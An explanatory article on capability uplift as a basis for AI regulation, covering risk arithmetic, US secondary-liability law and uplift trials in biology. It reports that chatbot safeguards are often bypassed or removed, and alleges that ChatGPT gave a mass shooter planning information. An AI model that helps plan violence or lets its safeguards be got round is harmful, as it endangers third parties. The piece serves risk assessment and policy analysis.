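# Capability uplift as the test for which AI systems to regulate and which to treat as neutral tools

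## What uplift means and why it might decide who is regulated

In AI policy, uplift is how much an AI model raises a person's chance of completing a task, compared with a stated baseline such as using the internet without AI. The term is mostly used for harmful tasks, such as making chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear (CBRN) weapons or breaking into computer networks. AI companies already use uplift in their safety policies to decide when a model needs stronger protection, and some lawmakers have written similar ideas into rules. A more ambitious proposal would use uplift to decide which models carry special legal duties and which the law can treat like any other tool.

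The proposal addresses the difficulty of deciding which of today's leading models need controls. A regulator cannot go by a model's purpose, because these models are general-purpose. A student revising for a chemistry exam, a researcher working on a vaccine and someone planning a poisoning can all use the same model, and some of their questions will be identical. A model's form doesn't help either, because a model is a very large file of numbers that looks much the same whether or not it could help with a weapon. According to *Legal Considerations for Defining "Frontier Model"*, even the developers of the most advanced models may not know everything their model can do once they have built it. Lawmakers have often relied instead on the amount of computing power used in training. This is easy to measure, but it is a proxy for capability, which is itself a proxy for risk.

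Under the proposal, a model provider (the company that develops a model and offers it to others) would have more obligations the more of a harmful task its model did for the user. If the model helped people through most of the steps of making a weapon, the provider would have to maintain strong safeguards against misuse, such as refusals, filters, monitoring and checks on customers. If the model added almost nothing, it would count as a neutral tool, and the provider would not be held responsible for what a few users did with it.

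The rival view is that a chatbot is already a neutral tool. Like a search engine, it serves the student and the poisoner alike, much of what it tells people is somewhere on the web, and the harm comes from the person who acts on it. This comparison implies that a chatbot helps a would-be attacker about as much as a search engine does, which someone could check. In *Towards Risk Analysis of the Impact of AI*, Walsh (2024) compared an attacker who has a search engine with the same attacker who also has a chatbot. Walsh thought it reasonable to assume that the chatbot raised the chance of success, since it makes public information easier to get at, but did not know by how much. Without knowing the size of the change, a risk manager can't tell whether it matters.

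### A difference and a ratio

Uplift compares p₀, the chance that a person completes the task with the baseline resources, with p₁, the chance when they also have the model. It can be expressed as a difference, p₁ − p₀, in percentage points, or as a ratio, p₁ ÷ p₀. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) uses the ratio and calls it "efficacy uplift".

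Uplift can be measured as the ratio of success rates with and without a model, or as the difference between them, and either figure can mislead without the other. A model that raises the success rate from 1% to 2% and one that raises it from 40% to 80% both double people's chances. But among a thousand people who try, the first model adds 10 successes and the second adds 400, a gap that only the difference reflects.

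For rare disasters, even a small increase in probability can matter. *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* (Righetti, 2025) estimates that if AI systems could coach people through both laboratory work and attack planning, the yearly chance that a lone attacker starts an epidemic might rise from 0.15% to 1.0%. That increase is less than one percentage point, but it would make an event that could kill millions nearly seven times as likely.

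Which group gains most can also depend on the measure used. Righetti's central guess is that coaching would raise the share of laboratory biologists with doctorates who could do the technical part from about 20% to 40%, and the share of science and engineering graduates from about 1% to 11%. The biologists gain more by difference (20 points against 10), but the graduates gain more by ratio (elevenfold against twofold). There are also about 20 million graduates and only 150,000 biologists, so coaching would add around 2 million capable graduates and around 30,000 capable biologists. These inputs are one researcher's judgements, but they show why anyone who reports uplift should give p₀ and p₁ for a named group of people, not just the difference or ratio.

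Organisations do not yet use the word "uplift" consistently, and *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) collects several conflicting uses. The research institute RAND applies it to any increase in human performance from access to AI, while the UK's AI safety institute applies it to bad actors and harmful tasks. OpenAI has sometimes used it for the improvement from one model version to the next, even though that does not measure any change in human performance. Company thresholds can be just as vague. One depends on "material uplift", and *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) notes that the company never specifies how much uplift is material.

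Uplift can also be negative, despite the name. A model that gives confident wrong answers can leave p₁ below p₀.

### A task as a chain of steps

Most serious harmful tasks have several stages: coming up with an idea, getting and making what it requires, and using the result. Failure at any stage ends the attempt. If the stages are independent, the chance of completing the task is the product of the chances of completing each stage.

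Suppose a person has a 50% chance of succeeding at each of a task's five steps. Their chance of finishing is 0.5^5, or about 3%. One model raises their chance of success on two of the steps to 90%. Another does four of the steps for them, with a 95% chance of success at each, and leaves one physical step, where their chance is still 50%.

| Help from the model | Chance of finishing | Difference | Ratio |
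|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3% | – | – |
| Two steps raised to 0.9 | 10% | 7 points | 3.2 |
| Four steps done at 0.95 | 41% | 38 points | 13 |

The second model does twice as many steps as the first one helps with, and adds more than five times as many percentage points to the overall chance of success. Because the chances of success at each step are multiplied together, improving one weak step makes improving the next more valuable. A model capable of end-to-end completion, which carries the task from first plan to working result, would bring the overall chance to 77% if it had a 0.95 chance of success at each of the five steps.

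However, as long as the physical step stays at 0.5, no amount of help with the other four can lift the user's total chance of success above 50%. If that step were at 0.01, the same model's help with the other four would leave the user with a 0.8% chance. So the share of a task that a model completes is different from the uplift it gives, and the proposal needs both. The link between them is the remaining work, which is the skill, time, tools and materials that the user must still supply.

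Walsh used the same arithmetic on scores from an early OpenAI exercise in which 100 people, half of them using a chatbot, wrote answers to five planning tasks. Walsh treated the accuracy scores as probabilities of success, multiplied them across the five tasks and assumed that a success would cause 100,000 deaths. The result was 500 expected deaths without the chatbot and 1,700 with it. An increase of about 28% per step is enough to produce that gap. These figures are not a forecast, because a mark out of ten for a written answer is a poor substitute for the probability of carrying out the task, and OpenAI had found no statistically significant difference between the groups. But the calculation shows how a difference too small to notice at any one step can become large by the end.

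The weak point is the assumption that the steps are independent, because people who are good at one step tend to be good at the others. Suppose half of those who try are skilled and manage each of the five steps nine times in ten, while the other half are beginners who manage each step one time in ten. The average at every step is still 0.5, but the group's real success rate is about 30%, not 3%, and practically all the successes come from the skilled half. If everyone then gets the model that raises two steps to 0.9, the skilled gain nothing because they already succeed at that rate, and the beginners still usually fail at the other three steps. The overall rate hardly changes, whereas multiplying the averages predicted a threefold gain. The four-step model raises the success rate of the skilled from 59% to 73%, and that of the beginners from one in 100,000 to about 8%.

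The mathematical fix is to make each step's chance conditional on success at the earlier steps. The product is then exact even if the steps depend on one another. Murray and colleagues ask their experts for these conditional chances. Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026), in *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, write their model the same way, but they acknowledge that their step chances do not vary with the attacker's level and that they neglect correlation between stages. The example above suggests that this is a serious omission. Both groups also allow for steps that any one of several methods can complete. If two independent methods each have a 50% chance of working, there is a 75% chance that at least one works, so an AI model can help an attacker just by adding a second method.

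The best-known chain model in biosecurity, from Sandberg and Nelson's *Who Should We Fear More* (2020), predates today's chatbots. Sandberg and Nelson asked which kind of actor is most likely to cause a biological attack or accident. They assumed that weak actors vastly outnumber powerful ones and that the chance of success at each step rises with an actor's power along an S-shaped curve. They concluded that the source would probably be a powerful actor, despite there being far fewer of them, because weak actors are less likely to succeed at every step of a long chain. As the number of steps falls, the most likely source quickly shifts to weaker actors.

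An invented example shows how sharp the switch is. Suppose weak actors succeed at each step 50% of the time, strong actors succeed 90% of the time, and there are a hundred weak actors for every strong one. If the task takes ten steps, a success is more than three times as likely to come from the strong actor as from all hundred weak ones together. If it takes three steps, a success is about seventeen times as likely to come from the weak ones. A model that does some of the steps for the user shortens the chain in this way, which is the best theoretical reason to worry about novices.

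Sandberg and Nelson also found that when steps differ in difficulty, the hardest one holds actors back the most. Montague (2023) used that point to argue in reply that one step is so much harder than the rest that the danger lies with large research programmes, which leave traces that intelligence agencies can look for. (Montague presents the earlier paper as blaming the many small actors, but its abstract does not conclude that.) If Montague is right, help with the easy steps adds little, and a model should be judged by whether it helps with the hard one.

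### How many people try, and how much damage they do

The usual formula for expected harm multiplies the number of attempts in a year by the chance that an attempt succeeds and the damage that a success does. A model's marginal risk, the risk it adds, is the expected harm with the model minus the expected harm at the baseline.

A model can change any of the three terms. Murray and colleagues define "volume uplift" as the ratio of attempts with AI to attempts without it. Their companion paper, *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett and colleagues, 2025), separates the number of people who try from the number of attempts each person makes, because a model can both attract new people and speed up experienced ones. Because the terms multiply, a model that doubles both the number of attempts and the success rate quadruples expected harm, but a study of individual performance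 would show only the doubled success rate.

Righetti's estimate includes this effect. The coaching scenario raises the number of people able to engineer a virus from 89,000 to 981,000, and it also doubles the tiny fraction of science graduates who would try. Before any new safeguards, expected deaths rise from about 2,000 a year to 14,000, with a 90% range of roughly 1,200 to 305,000 for the second figure. It is debatable whether a range that wide can support a legal duty. Anterola and colleagues judged the evidence on biology too thin for any numerical threshold, though they did work through one for cyber attacks with illustrative values. A commenter on the LessWrong post *Quantitative AI Risk Assessment* went further and doubted that multiplying actors, attempts and impacts teaches much more than asking experts directly. The multiplication does at least show where two experts disagree.

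A model's risk also depends on how it is released. Some providers keep a model on their own servers and apply safeguards to its use. The November 2025 update of the *International AI Safety Report* (2025) found that sophisticated attackers got past such safeguards around half the time when they had ten attempts. Other providers publish open weights, the model files that anyone can download, run and modify. Users can then remove the safeguards, and, as the Centre for Future Generations' *Beyond the binary* stresses, nobody can contain a model after its release. Anterola and colleagues account for the form of release with a multiplier, which is 1 for public access through the provider's servers, lower for restricted access, and can be higher for open weights. Two models with identical p₁ in a laboratory trial may therefore pose quite different risks, and a rule based only on uplift per person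 would treat them the same.

### Four kinds of help

A model can help its user in roughly four ways, and the comparison with a search engine fits some of them better than others. For someone building a home weather station, a model can provide information, such as a wiring guide. It can give tailored advice, such as looking at a photograph of the half-built station and spotting that one sensor is in backwards. It can do design work by drawing the circuit and writing the software. It can also carry out the project by ordering the parts, then installing and testing the software, so that the user only has to plug the station in.

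Information raises the chance of success when the obstacle was a lack of knowledge, but if the facts are already public, the gain over a search engine may be small. Tailored advice helps more, because much practical skill is knowledge that experts find hard to write down and instead pass on in person, by correcting mistakes. The company threshold for "material uplift" mentioned earlier refers to "expert-level, interactive instruction", and Righetti's two coaching scenarios also involve this kind of advice.

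AI design work can change how much harm results as well as how likely it is. In Righetti's estimate, adding AI that helps identify more dangerous viruses raises expected deaths from 14,000 a year to 50,000. In 2024, Walsh doubted that AI design would produce anything that slower conventional methods could not, and preferred to assume the consequences would be equal until someone showed otherwise.

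A model that carries out a plan is not comparable to a search engine, which does not do so. It also lets one person start many attempts at once. Nearly every step of a cyber attack takes place on a computer, so a model could in principle do all of them, whereas a physical weapon still requires someone to do some of the work by hand.

The chain model gives a reason not to rank the four by danger and assign duties by rank. Someone with a 0.95 chance of completing each of four steps and a 0.01 chance of completing a fifth has a total chance of 0.8% of completing all five. A model that executes the four easy steps flawlessly brings the total to 1%. A single piece of information that instead lifts the fifth step to 0.5 brings the total to 41%.

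## What the law already treats as a neutral tool

A maker is not usually liable for crimes that customers commit with its product. The exceptions fall under secondary liability, which is liability for someone else's wrong. American courts have been deciding for more than forty years when these exceptions apply to makers of new technology. They have no single test, because copyright owners, housing groups, terrorism victims and the government of Mexico have all sued under different laws. In most of these cases, the outcome depended little on how much the product helped the wrongdoer.

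### Video recorders, file sharing and internet access

Sony's Betamax was the first video recorder for home use. Universal and Disney sued Sony, arguing that viewers were illegally copying their broadcasts and that Sony had supplied the means. In *Sony v. Universal* (1984), the Supreme Court ruled for Sony by five votes to four. *U.S. Supreme Court Narrows Secondary Liability in Copyright Law* (Ochoa, 2026) explains that the majority borrowed a rule from patent law that protects sellers of ordinary articles of commerce. Under that rule, a copying machine "need merely be capable of substantial noninfringing uses". The Court found two such uses. Some copyright holders, including the major sports leagues and the children's presenter Fred Rogers, were happy for people to record their programmes to watch later. The Court also held that recording a programme to watch later was fair use even when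 the copyright holder objected.

The Betamax gave viewers a large capability uplift. Most had no practical way to copy a broadcast without a recorder, and with one they only had to press a few buttons. The Supreme Court majority in Sony v. Universal did not count this uplift against Sony.

Two decades later, Grokster and StreamCast distributed software that let people swap files directly between their computers. Most of the swapping infringed copyright, but the software also had lawful uses, so the companies relied on the Sony ruling. The Court ruled against them in *MGM v. Grokster* (2005), holding that a company is liable if it distributes a product "with the object of promoting its use to infringe copyright". It inferred that object from three facts: the companies had courted former users of Napster, a file-sharing service that had shut down after a court order; they had built no filters;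 and their advertising revenue grew with use of the software. Neither the lack of filters nor knowledge that users were infringing would have been enough by itself. A company with identical software and more careful marketing might have escaped liability, even though it gave its users the same help.

On 25 March 2026, the Court narrowed liability further in *Cox v. Sony*. Record labels had sent Cox, an internet provider, more than 163,000 notices of suspected infringement over two years. Cox had a 13-strike policy and closed only 32 accounts for repeat infringement, while it cut off hundreds of thousands of customers for not paying. A jury awarded the labels $1 billion, but the Supreme Court ruled unanimously for Cox, according to SCOTUSblog's *Cox Communications, Inc. v. Sony Music Entertainment* (2026). Under Justice Thomas's majority opinion, a copyright owner can prove that a provider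 intended its customers' infringement only by showing that the provider induced it or that the service was "tailored to" it, meaning that the service had no substantial lawful use.

For more than fifty years before the Cox ruling, lower courts asked whether a company knew of the infringement and materially contributed to it. Material contribution was the closest copyright courts came to asking how much a product helped. According to Ochoa, the ruling apparently abandoned that test.

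Justice Sotomayor, joined by Justice Jackson, agreed that Cox should win but wanted to leave room for other kinds of secondary liability. She reasoned that Cox knew someone was using a particular connection to infringe, but not whether it was a particular member of the household or a neighbour with the Wi-Fi password. Ochoa prefers her approach and faults the majority for treating a service like a product. Sony had no further contact with a recorder after selling it, whereas Cox kept serving the same customers and could learn what they did. Cotropia and Gibson (2026), in *Getting Online Copyright Right*, defend the majority. They accept that an internet provider would escape liability even if a customer announced a plan to pirate music, and point out that the same is true of the power company and the shop that sells the cables.

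### Roommates.com and the phrase "neutral tools"

The phrase "neutral tools" became common in law largely because of *Fair Housing Council v. Roommates.com* (2008), a case about Section 230, the 1996 law that protects websites from liability for content that other people provide. Roommates.com matched people looking for shared housing. It required them to state their sex, their sexual orientation and whether they had children, and to choose from menus what they would accept in a roommate. It then used their answers to filter searches and emails. Two fair-housing groups argued that this was unlawful discrimination.

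The federal appeals court for the Ninth Circuit held that Section 230 protected a blank box in which users could write whatever they liked, but not the compulsory questions or the filters. The court explained that a site offering neutral tools, such as an ordinary search engine, keeps its protection even when someone uses them for an unlawful search, but loses it if the site "contributes materially to the alleged illegality".

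The test in Roommates.com is which part of the content the site helped to create, not how much it helped. In the court's example, an editor who receives a message saying that someone did not steal a work of art keeps the protection after correcting the spelling throughout, but loses it by deleting the single word "not". Roommates.com eventually won because the same court decided in 2012 that fair-housing law does not cover the choice of a roommate.

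### Helping terrorists and gun traffickers

Courts come closer to measuring help in claims of aiding and abetting, which means knowingly giving substantial assistance to someone else's wrong. In 2017 a gunman killed 39 people at the Reina nightclub in Istanbul on behalf of ISIS. One victim's family sued Facebook, Google and Twitter because ISIS had used their platforms to recruit and raise money, and the companies' algorithms had recommended its posts. In *Twitter v. Taamneh* (2023), the Supreme Court unanimously rejected the claim.

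The Court used six factors from an older case, in which a burglar's partner who had kept his accounts was liable for a murder the burglar committed during a burglary. The factors are the amount of assistance, the nature of the act, whether the defendant was present, the defendant's relationship with the wrongdoer, the defendant's state of mind and how long the assistance lasted. The Court explained that these factors are meant to identify conscious and culpable participation in the wrong. The platforms had treated ISIS like any other user, and the family did not allege that ISIS had used the platforms to plan the attack.

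The opinion leaves two openings for an argument based on uplift. A plaintiff who can show a great deal of either knowledge or assistance needs to show less of the other. The Court also suggested that a supplier might be liable if it sold "such dangerous wares" that selling them to a terrorist group would itself amount to aiding an attack. It pointed to a wartime case in which a drug company had mailed a small-town doctor far more morphine than any normal practice could use.

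*Smith & Wesson v. Mexico* (2025) tested how far this reasoning protects a weapon's maker. Mexico sued seven American gun manufacturers and a distributor over guns that traffickers bought in the United States and supplied to drug cartels. A federal statute bars most suits against the gun industry, but Faegre Drinker's *Supreme Court Decides Smith & Wesson Brands, Inc. v. Estados Unidos Mexicanos* (2025) notes an exception for companies that knowingly break certain laws. Mexico therefore had to show that the manufacturers aided and abetted illegal sales by dealers. It alleged that they kept supplying dealers they knew were selling to traffickers, and that they designed and marketed some guns to appeal to the cartels, with Spanish names and images from Mexican history.

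The Court ruled unanimously for the manufacturers, although nobody disputed that guns are useful to cartels. Mexico had not identified particular criminal sales that the manufacturers assisted, and many law-abiding people also bought the guns. The manufacturers' failure to police dealers was at most indifference. Just Security's *SCOTUS Rules for Gun Manufacturers in Mexico Suit But Denies Blanket Immunity* stresses that the Court did not close the exception altogether, so a complaint with better evidence of participation could still succeed.

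### Instructions and free speech

*Rice v. Paladin Enterprises, Inc.* (1997) is the best-known case against the maker. In 1993 a contract killer murdered three people, including a disabled child, after studying a 130-page murder manual. The victims' relatives sued its publisher, Paladin. Judge Luttig went through the manual and showed that the killer had followed its advice on finding a client, carrying out the murders and hiding the evidence.

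Paladin relied on the First Amendment's protection of free speech. To get a quick ruling on that defence, it agreed that it had intended to attract and assist criminals, that it knew they would use the book to plan murders, and that the book had assisted this killer. The trial judge dismissed the case, but the federal Fourth Circuit appeals court reversed that ruling and sent the case to trial. According to *First Amendment Takes a Hit in Paladin Press Case*, an article from the publishers' association IBPA, Paladin's insurer chose not to face a jury, and Paladin withdrew the book.

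The appeals court had to explain why *Brandenburg v. Ohio* (1969) did not protect the manual. In that case, the Supreme Court protected speech in favour of breaking the law unless the speaker intends to provoke imminent lawless action and is likely to succeed. Luttig held that this protection covers advocacy, not a manual that supplies the means. He relied on earlier rulings against a man who sold instructions for making illegal drugs and against people who distributed a computer program for recording and analysing bets. The court in the betting case had called the program "too instrumental in and intertwined with the performance of criminal activity", which suggests that it gave some weight to how much the program helped.

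The amount of detail in the murder manual also mattered. Luttig found the instructions so complete that it was "as if the instructor were literally present" (*Rice v. Paladin Enterprises*, reprinted in Gillman, Graber and Whittington, 2013). But he said the First Amendment might block liability based on "mere foreseeability or knowledge" that someone could misuse information. He also distinguished Paladin from publishers whose readers copy a crime from a novel or a news report, because those publishers do not intend to help with the crime. Without Paladin's admissions, the families would have had to prove its intent. A publisher of chemistry textbooks would be in a much stronger position.

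### How little the amount of help decided

| Case | What the product did | What the court looked for | Result for the maker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sony | Made the copies | Substantial lawful uses | Won |
| Grokster | Found and transferred files | Promotion of infringement | Lost |
| Roommates.com | Asked the questions and filtered the answers | A hand in the unlawful part | Lost immunity, later won |
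| Taamneh | Hosted and recommended propaganda | Culpable participation | Won |
| Smith & Wesson | Supplied the guns | Culpable participation | Won |
| Cox | Carried the files | Inducement or tailoring | Won |
| Rice | Taught the method | Intent to assist crime | Lost on free speech |

The makers of the recorder and the gun were not held liable, even though the recorder did all of the copying and the gun fired the bullet. Purpose was decisive in Grokster and Rice. A defendant's knowledge of misuse helped the plaintiffs only if it was specific, and under Cox even specific knowledge may not be enough. Roommates.com's design counted against it because its menus produced the unlawful preferences. Gun regulators consider how much work a kit leaves to its buyer, but only to decide whether the kit counts as a firearm, not who is liable for its misuse.

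The law's focus on intent has a practical justification. Sony could not have sold a recorder that copied only with permission, and a power company cannot investigate every customer. If courts based liability on usefulness alone, the makers of the best general-purpose products would face the most liability. However, a small chance of catastrophe can justify precautions even when nobody at the company wants one, and rules about intent do little to encourage those precautions.

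### When the instructor is a chatbot

The law is least settled for tailored advice. Willems, in *Not Regulating AI Is Still a Regulatory Choice*, imagines a model that adapts a laboratory procedure to the user's equipment, works out why an attempt failed and proposes the next step. A murder manual gives every reader the same text, and readers have to find their own mistakes. Luttig's comparison with an instructor in the room therefore fits a chatbot better than it fitted the book. If the failed step was the hardest one, this advice could also provide most of the uplift.

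But a human instructor knows what the pupil is trying to do. The provider of a general-purpose model may have millions of users, and usually no employee has read a given user's conversation. Willems argues that a model acknowledging a user's illegal aim does not mean its developer intended to assist a crime. Under the reasoning in Cox and Taamneh, such a provider looks much more like Sony or Twitter than like Paladin, because its product has many lawful uses and it offers everyone the same service. A company that deliberately sold personalised help with crimes would be in Paladin's position.

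Ignorance is a weaker defence for the provider of a hosted model than it was for Cox. An internet provider sees an IP address and an infringement notice, whereas a model provider may have a record of everything the user asked, sometimes including the purpose. Patent courts treat wilful blindness as knowledge, but Ochoa notes that carelessness is not enough, because the company must believe that wrongdoing is highly probable and take deliberate steps to avoid confirming it. A provider that keeps serving an account after seeing a clear warning about it has much less of an excuse, at least under Sotomayor's approach.

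A developer that releases open weights cannot see what users do with them, just as Sony could not see what buyers did with its recorders. A court that looks for knowledge would therefore find less of it than with a hosted model, even though the developer's lack of control can make open weights riskier.

### Product or speech

Plaintiffs in recent AI cases have sued for negligence or for a defective product because neither claim requires proof that the company intended harm. The leading ruling came in *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, a case brought by a mother whose 14-year-old son took his own life after months of conversations with a companion chatbot. The company argued that the First Amendment protected the chatbot's output. Akin's *District Court Denies First Amendment Free Speech Rights for AI Chatbot* (2025) reports that a federal judge in Florida refused to dismiss the case on 21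 May 2025. The judge was "not prepared to hold" at that stage that the output was speech. She allowed product claims about defects in the app, but Reason's *AI, Free Speech, and Duty* points out that she excluded claims about "ideas or expressions within the app".

The case settled in January 2026, so no appeals court reviewed the ruling. *The Listener's First Amendment* (Dobson Santiago, 2026) contrasts that ruling with *Walters v. OpenAI*, in which a Georgia judge applied ordinary defamation law to a chatbot's false statement about a radio host and ruled for OpenAI in May 2025. Neither court decided whether AI output is speech. About a dozen further suits against OpenAI, for wrongful death and product liability, are proceeding together in San Francisco.

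Free-speech groups such as FIRE argue that the Constitution protects what chatbots produce, as does TechFreedom's *Why the First Amendment Protects AI* (2026). Dobson Santiago supports part of this argument by focusing on the audience's rights. The Supreme Court has long recognised a right to receive information, even from speakers who may have no rights of their own, such as foreign governments. A chatbot's user could have that right whether or not the chatbot counts as a speaker. To stop this from protecting every product that emits words, Dobson Santiago would let courts regulate a system's design while giving its ideas ordinary First Amendment protection. He admits that the line is hard to draw, because a chatbot's design is often visible only in what the chatbot writes.

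In *Winter v. G.P. Putnam's Sons* (1991), two people became gravely ill after using an encyclopedia to choose wild mushrooms. The Ninth Circuit refused to treat the book's contents as a product, though it accepted that navigation charts for pilots could be one, because a pilot uses a chart much like a compass. A chatbot that explains chemistry resembles the encyclopedia, while one that corrects someone's work step by step is more like the chart. The Free Speech Center's *How Does the First Amendment Govern Liability for AI* warns that broad liability for advice would lead developers to withhold some of the information that people find most useful.

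Suits over a mass shooting at Florida State University raise these issues where the user harmed other people. State authorities said ChatGPT had given the gunman information about timing, location and weapons (Martin, 2026, *Lawsuit accuses ChatGPT of helping gunman plan FSU mass shooting*). A victim's widow sued OpenAI in May 2026, and other suits followed. OpenAI has argued that it could not have known what the gunman planned (Law360, *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*). It has also asked the court to dismiss three of the suits, arguing that it is not liable for criminal use of factual information and that ChatGPT is not a product (Law360, *OpenAI Asserts ChatGPT Not Liable For 'Third Party' Crime*). The widow replies that the First Amendment does not shield the company.

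OpenAI also says that the information was publicly available, according to KSL's *Lawsuit blames ChatGPT maker OpenAI for helping plan a school shooting*. This argument brings these suits closest to the question of uplift, because a plaintiff in a negligence or product case must usually show that the harm would not have happened without the defendant's conduct or the defect. That is harder to prove if the gunman could easily have found the same information with a search engine. The court would have to compare what he did with what he would have done without the chatbot. Uplift studies make the same comparison for groups of people.

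## Trials that compare people with and without a model

In a human uplift trial, researchers set two groups of people the same task and give only one group an AI model. The difference between the groups' success rates estimates the uplift. If researchers assign the model at random, as they do with drugs in medical trials, the groups should be alike on average in talent, patience and everything else, so any gap comes from the model or from luck.

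### How to design a trial

In the summer of 2025, Active Site, a research nonprofit, ran the largest laboratory trial so far, bringing 153 people into a laboratory in Cambridge, Massachusetts, for four hours a day over eight weeks. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) describes the method.

The researchers accepted only novices, meaning people with no more than two weeks of hands-on experience in the relevant methods. Most were undergraduates and half studied biological subjects, which probably gave them a better start than a random member of the public. An independent statistician assigned them to groups using random numbers from a public source, so nobody running the trial could steer a promising student towards the chatbots. The participants knew whether they had a chatbot, but the people marking their work did not,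 because two coordinators collected the samples, mixed the two groups' work together and passed it on under code names.

The control group could use search engines, online textbooks and YouTube. Active Site blocked chatbots and the AI summaries in search results, and let people read discussion forums but not post on them. It also blocked email and messaging so that nobody could ask a knowledgeable friend. The other group had the same resources plus the leading models from OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic.

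Researchers must also decide whether to leave a model's safeguards on. A trial with safeguards on estimates what an ordinary user gets, including refusals. A trial with them off estimates what a user would get after bypassing them, or from an open-weight model. Active Site used models without the filters that normally block dangerous biology.

Researchers can't ask volunteers to make a weapon, so trials use proxy tasks, which are harmless but need the same skills. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (Romero-Severson, Harvey and colleagues, 2025) sets out criteria for a good proxy task. It should be safe even when a beginner gets it wrong, and it should resemble something an attacker would have to do. Researchers should be able to split it into segments, so that someone who fails one part can still try the next, and to measure success without relying on an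 observer's opinion. It should also be too hard for most of the control group, because if nearly everyone succeeded without AI, the model could not raise the success rate much.

A trial's endpoint is the result that counts as success. Careful researchers register it publicly before the trial, because anyone who measures twenty outcomes can usually find one that looks impressive. Active Site's main endpoint was completing all three core tasks in a sequence that models how scientists build a virus from its genetic code. Active Site also recorded success on each task and on the steps within it.

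A trial also needs enough statistical power, which is the probability of detecting an effect of a given size if the effect is real. Power increases with the number of participants, but for rare outcomes it depends mainly on how many of them succeed. The biggest problem with Active Site's trial turned out to be that too few participants succeeded.

### Trials at a computer

The cheapest trials stop once participants have written a plan or answered a set of questions. An early example, RAND (2024), compared plans for a biological attack by people with and without chatbots, and concluded that the models of the time did not substantially increase the risk. Plans written with one of the two chatbots scored slightly lower than plans written without a chatbot, and plans written with the other scored slightly higher. The trial had 36 participants and used public versions of the chatbots, which sometimes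 refused to help.

OpenAI's exercise from the same year, which produced the scores Walsh used in his arithmetic, recruited equal numbers of students and biologists with doctorates. Participants with access to the chatbot scored higher on accuracy, by 0.88 points out of ten among the biologists and 0.25 among the students, but neither difference was statistically significant. Both exercises are now mainly of historical interest because they tested models from the GPT-4 era.

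Later models produced a much larger effect. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026), Zhang, Knight and colleagues gave novices difficult computer-based ("in silico") biology problems from eight collections, with up to 13 hours for the longest. Novices who could use several mid-2025 models were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet (95% confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87). Novices with models also beat experts on three of the four collections for which experts' scores were available, although the experts had no AI and only 15 to 30 minutes per question. About 90% of participants reported little difficulty getting sensitive information despite the models' safeguards.

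The ratio is less impressive given the low success rates. *Novice Uplift?*, a critique, reports that accuracy rose from 5% to 17%, so novices with models still got most of the problems wrong. The ratio of those figures is 3.4 and the ratio of the odds is about 3.9, so 4.16 may be an odds ratio. The results for six of the eight collections also came from only ten people, all from non-scientific backgrounds, who alternated between working with and without AI. Alternating cancels out differences in talent, but ten people is a small sample. The other 47 participants had scientific training and could program, and each typically did one longer task.

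The models alone often scored higher than the novices using them. Zhang and colleagues infer that the novices did not know how to use the models well. Something similar may happen in medicine. Nature Asia's *LLMs may not improve public medical decision-making* (2026) describes a study suggesting that chatbots may not help the public make better health decisions. Uplift therefore depends on the user's skill with AI as well as on the model, and could grow as people practice more with models they already have.

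AI companies run smaller trials on harder tasks. For Claude Mythos Preview, a model from early 2026, Anthropic asked biologists with doctorates but no background in weapons or biodefence to write a complete laboratory protocol for recovering a difficult but already published virus. They had 16 hours, and the model's safeguards were off. Graders checked each protocol for 18 critical failures, any one of which would make the procedure fail. People using Mythos Preview averaged 4.3 critical failures, compared with 6.6 for those using the earlier Claude Opus 4.6. Anthropic reports that the Mythos Preview group's protocols were significantly better than the control group's.

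However, nobody wrote a complete protocol, and even the best plan had two critical failures. Every plan would have failed if followed exactly, whether or not the participant had used the model. The trial showed an improvement in the quality of plans but no gain in the chance of completing the task. The improvement could still matter to a team with an expert, who would have fewer mistakes to correct.

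This trial was also small. The total usually given, 33, includes five runs in which the model worked alone, and only six of the 28 people were in the control group. Secondary accounts report different average marks. One gives 0.64 out of 1 with Mythos Preview and 0.37 for the control group, but *Section 2*, an online summary of Anthropic's results, gives a control average of 0.27. Anthropic included an older trial with its own control group for comparison, so the two control averages may describe different people. In that older trial, users of Claude Opus 4.5 averaged 5.6 critical failures, fewer than users of its successor. The Opus 4.5 users had four days instead of three to complete their 16 hours, and either the extra day or chance could explain the difference.

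Anthropic also asked ten biologists to use Mythos Preview to plan a biological catastrophe. Outside experts judged that none of the plans was both greatly improved by the model and likely to work. The company repeated the exercise with the more advanced Claude Mythos 5, using five teams of three and combining different kinds of expertise. Anthropic reports that non-expert teams rated the model's help as moderate to high at most stages, but that every plan had critical gaps. In its chemical tests, people without relevant expertise did significantly better with the model than a control group with only the internet.

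A separate exercise with Mythos 5 produced a more worrying result on the defensive task of protecting a crop from an engineered disease. Six biologists, three specialists in plant disease and three generalists, each worked with someone skilled at using AI. Two of the three generalist teams outperformed all three specialist teams. Graders estimated that the work would have taken an average of 72.5 working days without AI, while the teams took 16 hours. But no team worked without the model, so the time saved rests on the graders' estimate. Three teams of each kind are also too few to show that the model cancelled out the specialists' advantage.

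### Two trials in the laboratory

People with a good plan can still fail to carry it out. Romero-Severson and colleagues tested this practical step by asking ten employees of Los Alamos National Laboratory, none of whom had worked in a biology laboratory, to carry out a common three-day procedure with bacteria. On the first attempt, three of the five people with OpenAI's o1 model succeeded, compared with one of the five who had only the internet. If the model made no difference, a result at least this favourable to it would still occur about a quarter of the time.

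The reported totals after a second attempt are four and three, though the description of the control group's attempts adds up to only two. Staff also helped people who got stuck. The pilot is more informative about how chatbots fail. During preparation, a version that could see and speak often told people to press a red button on machines that had no such button. The o1 model seemed to solve this problem, but some people found that reading its long answers slowed their work.

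Romero-Severson and colleagues conclude that uplift trials should focus on describing where and how a model helps, because people vary too much and trials are too small for formal tests of significance. Such descriptions would help a developer decide where to put safeguards, but they are less useful to a regulator who must decide whether a model's uplift exceeds a given level.

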